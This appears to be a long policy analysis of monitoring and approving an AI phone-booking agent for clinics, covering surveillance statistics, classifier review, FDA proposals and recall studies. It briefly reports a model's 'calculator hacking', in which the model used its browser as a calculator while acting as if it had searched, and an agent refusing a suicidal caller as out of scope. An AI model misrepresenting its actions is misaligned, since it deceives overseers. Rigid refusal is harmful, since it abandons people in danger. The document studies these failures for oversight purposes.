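Repeating the test also makes false alarms more likely. A team that runs it every week with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate has about a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest methods designed for continuous use. One such method is the cumulative sum chart, which keeps a running total that rises when results are worse than expected and falls when they are better. The team investigates if the total crosses a limit. Statisticians have applied a related method retrospectively to deaths after children's heart surgery in Bristol and to deaths among the patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many of them.

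Dolin and colleagues designed their framework for models that predict a diagnosis or a risk, and explicitly exclude language models. Kellogg and colleagues point out that a model trained on one hospital's patients will almost inevitably get worse as the patients change, whereas a language model was never fitted to a particular group of patients. A language model may also have been bad at a task from the first day, in which case a test for decline would not detect the problem. Dolin and colleagues also describe a test that compares current performance with a fixed minimum standard, which would suit the booking agent better, provided reviewers can score each call as right or wrong.

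A model provider can use automated classifiers to examine far more conversations than clinicians could read. The provider describes each kind of failure, has a model label conversations against the description, checks a sample of the labels by hand, and tracks how often each failure occurs. Williams and colleagues did this for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments, using another OpenAI model to label the final reply. They excluded enterprise and API traffic, which would probably include a clinic's booking agent.

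Kellogg and colleagues propose pooling results from tasks that use the same ability. They imagine a hospital where AI-written discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions each occasionally omit something. No single task shows a pattern, but the pooled results show that the model omits things when the input is too long. A model provider could likewise pool calls about symptoms from booking agents, pharmacies and insurers.

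Surveillance then depends on whether the classifier recognises the failure. In a study of software that advises on children's care, cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues, AI judges passed 89 to 100 per cent of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. In another, judges could barely tell a complete medical note from one with a fact removed. This weakness is worrying for the booking agent, because failing to tell a man with chest pain to get emergency help is an omission. The judges did somewhat better when they checked each fact in turn, so it may work better to ask a narrow question, such as whether a caller with chest pain was told to ring for an ambulance, than to ask whether the call was safe.

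The last method is to wait for incident reports. A patient, relative or clinician has to notice the harm, connect it with the agent and report it. Whoever receives the reports then has to recognise that several describe the same fault. Cases can be missed at every stage. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues think complaints and reports of serious events are unlikely to be enough on their own. Even a fully completed report may omit the useful details. In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association complains that the FDA's reporting tool has categories for malfunction, injury and death but none for problems specific to AI, such as a mismatch between a model's training data and the patients it serves.

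### How long detection takes

Suppose the agent that mishandles one emergency in 2,000 is used across the country and takes 10,000 emergency calls a day. It fails five times a day. If callers report 1 per cent of the failures, the first report arrives after 20 days on average, by which time the agent has failed about 100 times. The wait has a one in ten chance of exceeding 46 days. If clinicians instead review 200 random emergencies a day, they find the first failure after about 10 days, by which time the agent has failed about 50 times.

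The table adds other cases. It assumes that one call in 500 is an emergency, so the agent takes five million calls a day in total.

| Method | Average time to first detection | Failures by then | Emergency callers exposed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callers report 1 per cent of failures | 20 days | 100 | 200,000 |
| Clinicians review 200 random emergencies a day | 10 days | 50 | 100,000 |
| Clinicians review 200 random calls of any kind a day | 5,000 days | 25,000 | 50 million |
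| A classifier checks every emergency and catches half the failures | 10 hours | 2 | 4,000 |
| A classifier checks every emergency and catches 5 per cent of the failures | 4 days | 20 | 40,000 |

The average number of failures before the first detection is 1 divided by the share of failures that the method catches. For the classifiers and the callers' reports, wider use of the agent shortens the wait for a detection but doesn't change this number. For a team of clinicians of fixed size, the number rises because they see a smaller share of the calls.

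Reviewing a random sample of all calls is far too slow, as it was for the single clinic, so someone first has to pick out the emergencies. A search for words like "chest pain" will miss callers who describe their symptoms unusually. A classifier will also wrongly flag some well-handled emergencies. If it flags 1 per cent of them, clinicians have about 100 extra calls a day to read, which the same team could manage. They would still need to read some unflagged calls, because the classifier may miss a type of failure entirely.

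### Failures that a single test would find

Testing before launch can find failures much more easily when they follow a pattern. Suppose the agent handles every emergency correctly except when a caller reports jaw pain and sweating, which can be signs of a heart attack. It always treats these callers as dental patients. If one emergency in 2,000 fits this description, the agent still fails five times a day, and clinicians reviewing 200 random emergencies a day still need about 10 days to notice, after about 50 failures. But a tester who stages one call about jaw pain and sweating finds the fault before any caller is exposed to it.

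To expose a failure, a tester has to know which emergency call to stage. A tester who picks 1,000 emergencies at random has only a 39 per cent chance of including one that triggers the failure. This is a reason to have clinicians choose the tests. If they do, approval before deployment becomes much more attractive for failures that a clinician could predict.

Williams and colleagues developed a method for finding some failures before launch without having to anticipate them. They take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Classifiers count the failures in these replies to produce a forecast, which the team compares with what happens after release. When they applied the method retrospectively to GPT-5.1, an automated audit found a new kind of misbehaviour, "calculator hacking", which the company could therefore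 have discovered before release. The model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

The forecasts are less reliable for exact rates. For GPT-5.4, the method predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. The method is also likely to miss very rare failures. A simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

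An agent that uses tools is harder to simulate, because an unreleased agent can't safely change real appointments. In a separate experiment on coding agents, the team had another model imitate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation and other records. A model shown a real and a simulated version did no better than chance at picking the real one. A similar simulation might work for a calendar.

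This is the best answer to the claim that only real use reveals how an agent behaves, but the method needs records of real conversations, so somebody must have deployed an earlier system and recorded its conversations. A clinic launching its first agent could use recordings of its receptionists' calls, although people may speak differently to a machine.

### Early harm, unknown outcomes and cost

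The obvious objection to surveillance is that it reveals a fault only after the agent has made mistakes with real people. Fifty mishandled emergencies could include several deaths, and switching the agent off afterward doesn't help those patients.

Starting small greatly reduces this harm. Suppose the agent at first takes only 1 per cent of the calls, or 100 emergencies a day, and clinicians review all of them. They need 20 days on average to see a failure, twice as long as before, but they catch the first failure rather than the fiftieth, after 2,000 emergency callers have been exposed instead of 100,000. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues also mention silent trials, in which a system processes real cases without affecting anyone's care. For example, a receptionist could answer the phone while the agent's proposed replies went only to a reviewer. Silent trials expose nobody, but they are a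 form of testing before launch. A small launch also can't reveal a failure that occurs once in a million emergencies, which would take about 27 years to appear at 100 a day.

Someone must also be willing to stop the agent. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which results will trigger a return to the previous version. Kellogg and colleagues write that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to work without it, and suggest requiring them to practise important tasks unaided.

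Clinics also often cannot learn what happened to a patient. The man with chest pain might go to hospital, recover at home or die, and the clinic may never hear which. Dolin and colleagues call the shortage of data on true outcomes a central unsolved problem, even for models that make simple predictions. Researchers sometimes use substitutes such as billing codes or early readmission, but these can be misleading. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) describes the time and expertise needed for manual checks as prohibitive, and uses language models to assess a commercial tool that detects bleeding in the brain.

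For the booking agent, reviewers can avoid much of this problem by judging the reply instead of the outcome. Offering a man with chest pain and an aching arm an appointment in two days is wrong even if he turns out to have a pulled muscle. Reviewers will disagree about harder cases. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues report that two physicians' ratings commonly differ by 30 to 40 per cent or more. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore separate factual questions, such as whether an emergency instruction is present, from matters of judgement, such as whether a note is complete enough. Surveillance is much more trustworthy for factual questions.

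Surveillance is difficult mainly for small organisations working alone. If a clinician takes five minutes to review each call, reviewing 200 a day takes nearly 17 hours, or the work of two full-time people, which a national service could afford. The clinic hears from about 12 callers with possible heart problems a month, and could review all those calls in an hour. But if the agent mishandles one such call in 2,000, the clinic would wait about 14 years on average to see a failure. Small clinics can find rare failures only by sharing results or using a model provider that examines all their calls together.

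### Who should have to monitor

In autumn 2025, the FDA asked how companies and hospitals measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. It received more than 100 replies, according to MedTech Dive, a trade news site. The FDA stressed that it was not proposing a policy, but many of the replies were about whether monitoring should be compulsory and who should do it.

Device manufacturers opposed new requirements. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes the trade association AdvaMed, which argued that the FDA should rely on the quality management rules that already apply to every device. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association pointed to existing duties to monitor feedback, handle complaints, control faulty products and make improvements. According to MedTech Dive, this association also argued that "locked" models, which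 don't change by themselves, may not need monitoring after sale.

Hospitals wanted vendors to do the monitoring. The American Hospital Association asked for standards that would make vendors measure performance, investigate when it falls below a threshold and tell their customers. It argued that hospitals struggle to find flaws in opaque systems, and that rural hospitals in particular may lack the staff. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors to do the work. *Washington Download* (2025), a newsletter of the American Medical Informatics Association, reports that the association supported continuous monitoring and sharing data between institutions. Patients asked for more openness. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, told the FDA that when a device goes wrong, patients experience extra visits, extra tests and confusion, which the usual measures rarely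 record.

Coleman and Pencina had proposed a voluntary scheme that September in a paper for the Paragon Health Institute, a policy research group. It would cover only devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could cause meaningful harm. Hospitals using the same device would send summary data to a shared registry, which would alert the manufacturer, the hospitals and the FDA to problems. They doubt that the FDA could do this itself, because it has limited authority to order studies and lacks the resources. They expect manufacturers to join because early warnings would help them avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputations.

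Existing rules already require some surveillance, as the manufacturers say, but complaint handling misses patients who can't tell they were given bad advice. The point about locked models is weak for a general-purpose agent because its callers and tools can change while the model stays the same, and a fault present on the first day can cause harm without any change.

A voluntary registry would solve the problem of small numbers for the hospitals that joined, but the incentives to join may be too weak. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 per cent of FDA-registered AI health tools included a plan for surveillance after deployment. Some manufacturers may monitor their products without publishing a plan, but fear of lawsuits has evidently not made such plans routine. A manufacturer that suspects its product performs badly also has a reason to stay out of the registry.

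The American Hospital Association suggested that manufacturers with detailed monitoring plans should get easier clearance for new uses. It also asked the FDA to confirm that monitoring standards would not apply to administrative AI, such as scheduling tools. The booking agent would therefore be exempt even from the monitoring that hospitals want.

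## The case for limited approval followed by required monitoring

A third position combines approval before deployment with monitoring after it. A reviewer examines the booking agent before launch and permits it to do a small job for a limited number of callers. The permission lasts only while monitoring gives acceptable results, and the company can apply to widen it as those results accumulate.

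The main reason to combine approval with monitoring is that staged test calls expose predictable faults, while heavy use after launch exposes rare ones. Requiring a reviewer to rule out both kinds before launch would delay safe agents for a long time, but with no review at all, patients would run into faults that an afternoon of testing would have found.

Tying permission to monitoring also makes the company bear the consequences of missing evidence. An ordinary authorization stays in force until someone shows that the product is harmful, so a company that collects no data can keep selling. If permission instead expires after six months unless the company produces results, the company has to collect data to keep selling.

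For the clinic, a narrow permission might cover daytime calls at ten surgeries, with a receptionist on hand and an instruction to pass on every caller who mentions a symptom. A regulator could write these limits into an authorization. A model provider could directly enforce at least one of them by capping the number of requests it accepts from a customer.

A statistical rule of thumb can help set the pace of expansion. If reviewers check *n* emergency calls and find no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If the next stage adds *m* emergencies, the expected number of failures in that stage is below about 3*m*/*n*. That means up to about three failures in a stage as large as all the earlier ones together, and up to about 30 in a stage ten times as large. Doubling the total each time takes an agent from 1,000 emergencies to a million in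 ten steps. The last step alone adds about 500,000 calls, and checking them at five minutes each would take about 24 full-time reviewers a year. If reviewers check only half the calls throughout, the limit for each doubling rises from about three expected failures to about six.

The rule assumes that later callers resemble earlier ones, which may be false if the best-staffed surgeries volunteer first. It also works only for adding callers, not for giving the agent new tasks, because an agent that refers every caller with symptoms to a person produces no evidence about how it would handle them alone.

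### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released on 18 August 2026, is one of the most detailed official sketches of limited approval followed by required monitoring. The paper is not guidance, and the FDA states that it proposes no policy change and sets no expectations for the evidence companies must submit. The agency also left open whether it already has the legal authority to do what the paper describes.

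Many companies had expected the FDA to release draft guidance instead of a discussion paper, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law firm warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a similar paper about AI devices in general in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

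The 2026 paper concerns medical devices only, so it doesn't cover a booking agent that counts as office software. There is little experience to draw on even among devices. The FDA has authorized more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but MedTech Dive reports that most don't use generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes one exception, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model to hold the conversation, but a fixed protocol determines the medical content and a clinician supervises. This clearance is narrow in a different way, because it restricts what the model may decide rather than how many patients it may talk to.

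### The risk grid

The FDA would place each function of a device on a grid with two axes. One axis measures how independently the software acts, and has four positions: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other measures how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices authorized, reports these examples from the paper:

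| Function | What the software does | Harm from an error |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Informs | Lower |
| Advising whether chest pain needs an emergency department | Informs | Higher |
| Advising how to adjust a dose of long-acting insulin | Informs | Higher |
| Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Acts alone | Lower |
| Starting orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke | Acts alone | Higher |

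Advice about chest pain ranks as risky even though the software takes no action itself. The FDA would judge the advice by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make a reply less directive. A chat can also begin with general information and end in a recommendation, so the agency is considering whole conversations as they would realistically unfold. It may rank a function as riskier when it is meant for patients rather than doctors, because patients are less able to check the output. Sending everyone to the emergency department would also count as a harm.

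The booking agent is hard to classify because offering an appointment in two days is usually trivial but could be fatal for the man with chest pain. The grid gives the right answer in his case only if the assessor considers the calls patients will actually make, as well as the job the clinic intended the agent to do.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples, because the line between informing and directing isn't obvious and two companies could place similar products differently. It also fears that sharp jumps in requirements would lead manufacturers to design around a boundary instead of reducing risk. It opposes treating a function as riskier merely because a patient uses it, since information to discuss at a future appointment is very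 different from advice to change a dose today.

That last objection is fair when a clinician sees the information before anyone acts on it, but the booking agent deals with callers directly, with no clinician involved. Covington raises a more basic problem, that developers can't tell from the grid whether their software is a device or how much evidence each region would require.

### Tests of competence before sale

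The FDA suggests evaluating these products somewhat as medicine evaluates doctors. Examiners test a doctor on a sample of the abilities that the job requires, and a company would do the same with its device. The first stage, benchmarking, uses large numbers of prepared cases without patients. It has ten elements, and the company would use those relevant to its device:

| Group | Elements |
|---|---|
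| Safety | Recognising emergencies and escalating them; staying in scope; expressing uncertainty and deferring to clinicians |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge; gathering and analysing information; calculations and measurements; communication |
| Generalisability | Consistency across repeated, reworded and long conversations; performance across groups of patients |
| Agentic skills | Planning safely, noticing tool errors and involving a human before irreversible actions |

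Escalation matters most for the booking agent. Testers would measure how quickly it escalates as a situation develops and whether it reassures people too readily. A staged caller might ask to move an appointment, mention feeling tired, and bring up an aching arm only when the agent offers a date. Testers would also count unnecessary escalations, so a company couldn't pass by having its agent tell everyone to call an ambulance.

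Tests of scope check whether users can push the software outside its permitted job by trickery, emotional pressure or talking for a long time. Refusing too much also counts as a failure. A strict limit on scope can keep an agent from escalating an emergency. An agent that replies "I can only help with appointments" to a woman who says she won't be alive next week has stayed within scope. A company should therefore run tests of scope and escalation on the same calls, and require the agent to go far enough outside its ordinary job to pass an emergency to a person.

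The tests apply to the finished product, including its instructions, tools and interface. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, concludes that good results for the underlying model alone probably won't show that a product built on it is competent.

Graders would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model developer, even when the grader is a language model. An independent grader can still grade poorly, as Abou Mrad and colleagues' examples of lenient AI judges show. The FDA also recognises that public benchmarks may have leaked into a model's training data, become too easy, or may not represent real patients. It suggests, among other measures, that outside organisations keep secret test sets.

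The second stage is clinical confirmation, for which the FDA lists five approaches in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

1. The company runs the device on past inputs from real patients.
2. The company runs a silent trial, which the FDA calls a shadow deployment.
3. Trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
4. Clinicians judge how the device handled real cases, sometimes without knowing which responses came from it.
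5. The company runs a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial.

Not every device would need a prospective study. A shadow deployment would suit the booking agent because it would give evidence about emergencies before the agent was allowed to handle any. However, it would not show how callers respond to the agent itself. For example, a man might mention his chest pain to a receptionist who asks how he is, but not to a machine that asks for his date of birth.

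The choice of comparison could decide whether a device passes. Wilson Sonsini reports that the FDA is considering comparing devices with a panel of clinicians, with typical clinicians in practice, or with whatever care the patient would get without the device, which might be none. An agent that misses one heart attack in 50 would compare poorly with an experienced triage nurse, but it might save lives at a surgery where nobody answers the phone at night. A limited approval could therefore allow the agent only at night.

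### Less certainty before sale in return for monitoring

The FDA then asks whether it should sometimes accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale, in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. It lists three familiar kinds of monitoring: benchmarks repeated on a schedule and after events such as a change of model; clinicians' reviews of sampled conversations; and checks for drift, meaning a decline in performance as conditions change. It also asks whether AI agents could do some of this monitoring, and how to evaluate those agents.

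Innolitics, a consultancy, strongly supports the exchange, and its author proposed something similar at an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024. Innolitics makes the familiar point that a study before sale captures only one version of a model and one population. It also argues that paying for such a study before earning any revenue can bankrupt a company. It expects the exchange to save companies money and give the FDA more evidence.

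Innolitics sells services to companies that would benefit from this approach, and part of its case is weak. It says that any serious manufacturer will monitor its product anyway. If so, the FDA would be giving up evidence before sale in return for monitoring that would happen regardless. The FDA gains from the exchange only if it forces monitoring on companies that would otherwise skip it, or gets data it would not otherwise see.

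It would be sensible for the FDA to leave until after approval only the questions that need large numbers of real patients to answer. Before approval, it would still require every easy test, such as staged calls about chest pain, that checks for a severe and foreseeable failure.

The FDA has had a version of this option for years. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, a post on the FDA Law Blog, Lenz (2026) points to existing guidance under which the agency can authorize a device despite remaining questions about its effectiveness if further data will be collected after sale. She adds that, in her firm's experience, the FDA's device centre has been reluctant to do this.

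Her remark is a regulatory consultant's observation rather than a count of decisions, but the reluctance would be easy to understand. If the FDA lets a device through despite doubts and it kills someone, the agency gets the blame, whereas few people notice the patients whom an earlier release would have helped. The agency may also doubt that it could quickly remove a product from the market if the promised data were bad or never came. Lenz thinks some of the proposed controls after sale may require new legal powers.

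### Planned changes and unplanned ones

Monitoring also has to deal with products that change. When the FDA authorizes a device, it can also authorize a predetermined change control plan, which lists changes the maker may later make without a new submission. The plan describes each change, how the maker will test it and what result it must reach, and assesses the risks. For example, a company with an authorized triage agent might plan to add Spanish and commit to releasing it only if the agent recognises emergencies as well in Spanish as in English.

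Covington dates the first of these plans to 2020, before Congress had expressly authorized them or the FDA had published guidance. Congress wrote them into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later. The plans are a form of limited approval, because the FDA gives advance permission only for changes that meet a stated test.

The difficult case is a change that the device maker didn't choose. Suppose a company builds its triage agent on version A of a model, and the model provider releases version B and announces that it will retire version A in six months. If the company's plan covers a successor model, the company can run the original benchmarks on version B and switch if the results meet the original thresholds. If version B fails, the company can stay on version A for six months but must then fix or withdraw the product. If the plan doesn't cover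 the change, the company may need to go back to the FDA.

In 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether rerunning a performance test nightly would be enough to catch unannounced changes to a model. A contract that locks the model version and requires notice of changes would serve a device maker better, and Innolitics advises companies to negotiate one now.

According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering controls on changes that range from a record in the manufacturer's quality system to FDA authorization before the change takes effect. Repeating the benchmarks would be enough for faults that the benchmarks can find. But earlier monitoring results on rare failures would not carry over to version B, which may fail on different calls, so strictly the count of successfully handled emergencies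 would restart at zero.

Model replacement is a serious problem for any scheme that widens permission gradually. If a thousand clinics use the booking agent, together they hear from about 400 callers a day with a possible heart problem, and would need nearly seven years to reach a million such callers. No current model is likely to stay in service that long. A practical compromise would be to run version B on the same calls as version A without letting it act, then give it a small share of the calls, and then the rest. But this works only if the provider keeps version A available during the transition, and a device maker cannot force it to do so without a contract.

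### A confidential file from the model developer

The FDA has proposed a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File" to address device makers' lack of knowledge about the models they use. A model developer would submit information to the FDA in confidence, and device makers could refer to it in their applications with the developer's permission. The FDA suggests including the model's architecture, the origins of its training data, known failures in health care, results for different groups of patients, safeguards, access to audit logs and commitments to give notice of updates.

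A file would not authorize the model for any medical use. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that device makers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness themselves. With the file, the FDA would not have to ask 50 companies for information they don't have about the same model. But because the file is confidential, device makers and clinics would still not have that information.

It is also unclear why a model developer would submit such a file. The FDA mentions the "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics thinks a file could attract customers who want an easier review, and a developer competing for medical business might agree. A developer whose terms forbid uses that need clearance, as Google's API terms did in April 2025, would not have that reason to submit one. The commitment to announce updates is probably the most valuable item on the list, and a developer could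 promise customers that by contract without a file.

### Licensing an AI as a doctor

Several writers have proposed regulating clinical AI the way medicine regulates its own practitioners. Innolitics lists three papers that the FDA cites for the idea: a licensure framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* (2026), a paper by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* (2026), and one by Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025). The FDA borrowed the general approach and adapted it to device law.

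A doctor trains, passes examinations, practises under supervision, and then works more independently. After that, the doctor is periodically reassessed, and in some places results are reported publicly. A licensing authority can suspend a doctor who proves dangerous. Each step has a counterpart for an AI, such as benchmarks in place of examinations, a supervised trial in place of residency, and renewal that depends on performance.

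Licensing is particularly attractive for a general-purpose agent because a doctor's licence covers much more than the job an employer has in mind, whereas a device authorization starts from an intended use. A dermatologist, for example, is expected to recognise an emergency when a patient collapses in the waiting room. If an agent had to show that it could recognise emergencies before it was licensed to speak to patients on any subject, the examination would cover the booking agent's trouble with chest pain.

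An examination shows less about a language model than about a person. A person who can explain how to treat a heart attack almost certainly also knows that a patient with crushing chest pain needs urgent care. A language model's high score on difficult questions gives less assurance that it will handle an easier case in unfamiliar wording. The Chamber of Commerce makes a related objection to the word "competency", which it says implies a general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a case needs escalation. That seems right for a device with a fixed job, but testing only the stated tasks would not show how a system handles a call that nobody expected.

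An AI agent also works at a much larger scale than a doctor. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day for 200 days a year sees about 120,000 in a 30-year career. The booking agent at a thousand clinics takes 200,000 calls in a day, and every copy has the same faults. Medical boards can act slowly because one bad doctor harms a limited number of patients. A board for AI would need the data and the power to suspend an agent within hours.

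### The precertification pilot

The FDA has tried before to replace some review with monitoring. In 2017 it launched a software precertification pilot with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Verily. The agency would appraise the company before the product, judging its commitment to patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a proactive culture. A company that passed could then sell lower-risk software after a shorter review, or none, and would collect data on how the software performed in use.

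In 2018 three Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren, questioned whether the FDA had the legal power to do this. The FDA tried to test the approach within its existing De Novo route but had few suitable products to test it on. It concluded in its final report in September 2022 that such a scheme would require new legislation, and the pilot ended.

The pilot therefore gives almost no evidence about whether monitoring makes up for a lighter review. It ended because of limited legal powers and a shortage of products, not because precertified software had harmed patients. The 2026 paper could run into the same legal problem, since the FDA has again described trading lighter review for monitoring without settling whether the law allows it. Change control plans fared better, perhaps because they needed much less from Congress.

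Vetting companies would be a poor way to control repurposing, because a good company can still build an agent that mistakes a heart attack for a toothache, and a careful model provider can still sell access to a clinic that does no testing.

A newer pilot comes closer to limited approval. Under TEMPO, which the FDA announced in December 2025, selected manufacturers can offer digital health devices to certain Medicare patients before authorization while collecting and reporting performance data. Innolitics writes that the company Limbic joined in August 2026 with a generative AI device for depression. Good data from TEMPO could show whether granting early access in return for monitoring works, if the FDA also publishes what happened to patients who did badly.

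### Support and opposition

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Much of the disagreement concerns responsibility. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals lobbied for technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them.

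Manufacturers know the most about the software, but a hospital is more likely to learn that a patient came back in an ambulance. If limited approval left all the monitoring to manufacturers, they would depend on data that only hospitals have. The FDA has asked how to divide the monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, institutions and professional bodies.

The Chamber of Commerce wants requirements to rise in proportion to risk and to take account of safeguards, performance evidence and controls after sale. In principle, this is compatible with granting limited approval in exchange for required monitoring. It is less certain that manufacturers would accept new duties, since their trade associations opposed them in 2025. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed had taken a similar position on generative AI. AdvaMed argued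 that the FDA's powers before and after sale were already sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market.

Existing powers may be enough to encourage monitoring but not to require it. RAPS reported that one group, commenting on the FDA's 2025 draft guidance for AI devices, complained that the draft encouraged but did not require monitoring after sale, and did not clearly set out mechanisms such as periodic reports or outside audits. If the FDA relaxed its review on those terms, patients would face more uncertainty with no guarantee that anyone was monitoring the devices.

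The FDA's advisers were more demanding about products for mental health. At a meeting in November 2025, they discussed randomised trials before sale, with long follow-up to capture lasting effects and harms, according to Mondaq. They also wanted clear escalation procedures, monitoring for changes in the AI models, and real-time reports of harm. Their advice combines approval before deployment with surveillance after it, without weakening either, which is easier to justify where a single bad reply could contribute to a suicide.

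## What approval of medical devices has caught and missed

Supporters of approval and supporters of surveillance disagree about how many dangerous faults a reviewer can find in advance. The FDA's public lists of authorized medical devices and recalls offer a way to check. A recall soon after authorization suggests that the review missed something. Nearly all the AI devices on these lists do one narrow job, such as finding a fracture on an X-ray, so they should have been easier to review than a general-purpose agent.

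### Early recalls of AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI-enabled devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. It found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3 per cent). Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls, and delayed or lost functions for another 44.

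Manufacturers began 79 of the recalls (43 per cent) within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. That comparison is a little unfair, since many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall. After allowing for each device's time on the market, the team estimated that about 3.4 per cent of devices had a first recall in the first year, 3.1 per cent over the next two years, and 1.7 per cent over the two years after that. The risk still seems highest at the start, as one would expect if many of the faults were present when the FDA cleared the device.

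The team also looked at whether the FDA's public summaries reported any clinical validation, either on existing patient data or in a prospective trial. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for type of company, year of clearance and medical specialty. However, devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch quickly. Public companies may also sell more units, so more people would be likely to notice a fault, and the analysis didn't adjust for sales.

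*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices and reports recalls for 43, typically about 15 months after authorization. Its sample also came from the FDA's list, so the two studies cover many of the same products.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Devices with a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6 per cent) |
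| None | 218 | 17 (7.8 per cent) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2 per cent) |

In the raw data, devices with missing information were recalled three times as often as devices with a study, close to what Lee and colleagues found. In Ren and colleagues' statistical model, the risk of recall is 1.39 times as high, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.84 to 3.52, so the true effect could be large or nil. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year is 3.7 per cent with a study and 4.9 per cent without one, and the ranges around these estimates overlap almost entirely.

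The studies agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size. They differ partly because Ren and colleagues used a method that pulls weak associations towards zero, which is sensible with only 43 recalled devices and more than 30 variables. They also adjusted for problems reported after launch, such as wrong outputs. If poor testing leads to recalls through these problems, the adjustment hides some of its effect.

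Even the raw figures show a limit to what more testing could achieve. If the missing studies accounted for the whole difference, every device would have had a 2.6 per cent chance of recall with a study, and about 23 of the 43 devices would still have been recalled.

Ren and colleagues also classified the problems reported for each device. Among the 43 recalled devices, the most common kind, reported for 12, concerned use that departed from what the manufacturer expected. The researchers suggest that such problems may arise when people deploy a device in situations unlike its original setting, as when a booking agent starts taking calls about chest pain. A report of unexpected use doesn't prove that the unexpected use caused the recall, but if it did, a clinical study in the original setting would probably have missed the problem.

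It is unclear how many patients these faults affected. The recalls for errors in diagnosis or measurement covered about 935,000 units, but one copy of a program may analyze thousands of scans. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that manufacturers didn't label as recalls, so faults that companies fixed quietly would not appear in their figures.

### Accuracy and patient outcomes

More than half the devices in Ren and colleagues' sample had a clinical performance study, but very few AI devices have public evidence that they improve patients' health. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 to registered trials. The main measure was accuracy or another proxy for patients' health in 28 of those trials,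 and an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life, in three. Radiology had 1,059 devices and three registered trials.

These counts don't conflict, because a clinical performance study may only check a program's answers against existing scans. The figure of three also covers only public evidence. The team found the trials through links in the FDA's device summaries, so it would have missed any that weren't linked, and it had no access to data that companies gave the FDA in confidence.

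A trial of patient outcomes isn't always necessary. If a program measures the width of an artery and doctors already know what to do with the measurement, showing that it is accurate may be enough. A trial of outcomes matters more when the benefit depends on what people do next. If the booking agent correctly tells the man with chest pain to call an ambulance, but he waits because he doesn't take a machine seriously, a test of the agent's replies would still count this as a success.

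### How thin evidence passes from one device to the next

*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* points out that a new device may inherit its predicate's flaws, because 510(k) clearance rests on similarity to the predicate. The new device can then serve as a predicate itself.

Small losses can also build up along a chain of devices, each compared with the one before. Suppose each new device is 5 per cent less effective than its predecessor, but tests are too imprecise to show it. After seven generations, the latest device is about 30 per cent less effective than the first (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70), although every comparison looked acceptable.

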